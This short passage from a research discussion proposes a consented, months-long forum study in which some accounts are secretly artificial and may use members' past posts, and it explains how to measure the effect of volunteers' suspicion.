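Researchers could ask forum members to join a study lasting several months, and tell them that some accounts would be artificial and might use the members' past posts. Members would not know which accounts these were until the end. Chen and colleagues left the players of their description game similarly uncertain. Volunteers would probably be more suspicious than ordinary users, which might make the measured effect smaller. Researchers could estimate how much smaller by telling some volunteers to expect many artificial accounts and others only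 a few.
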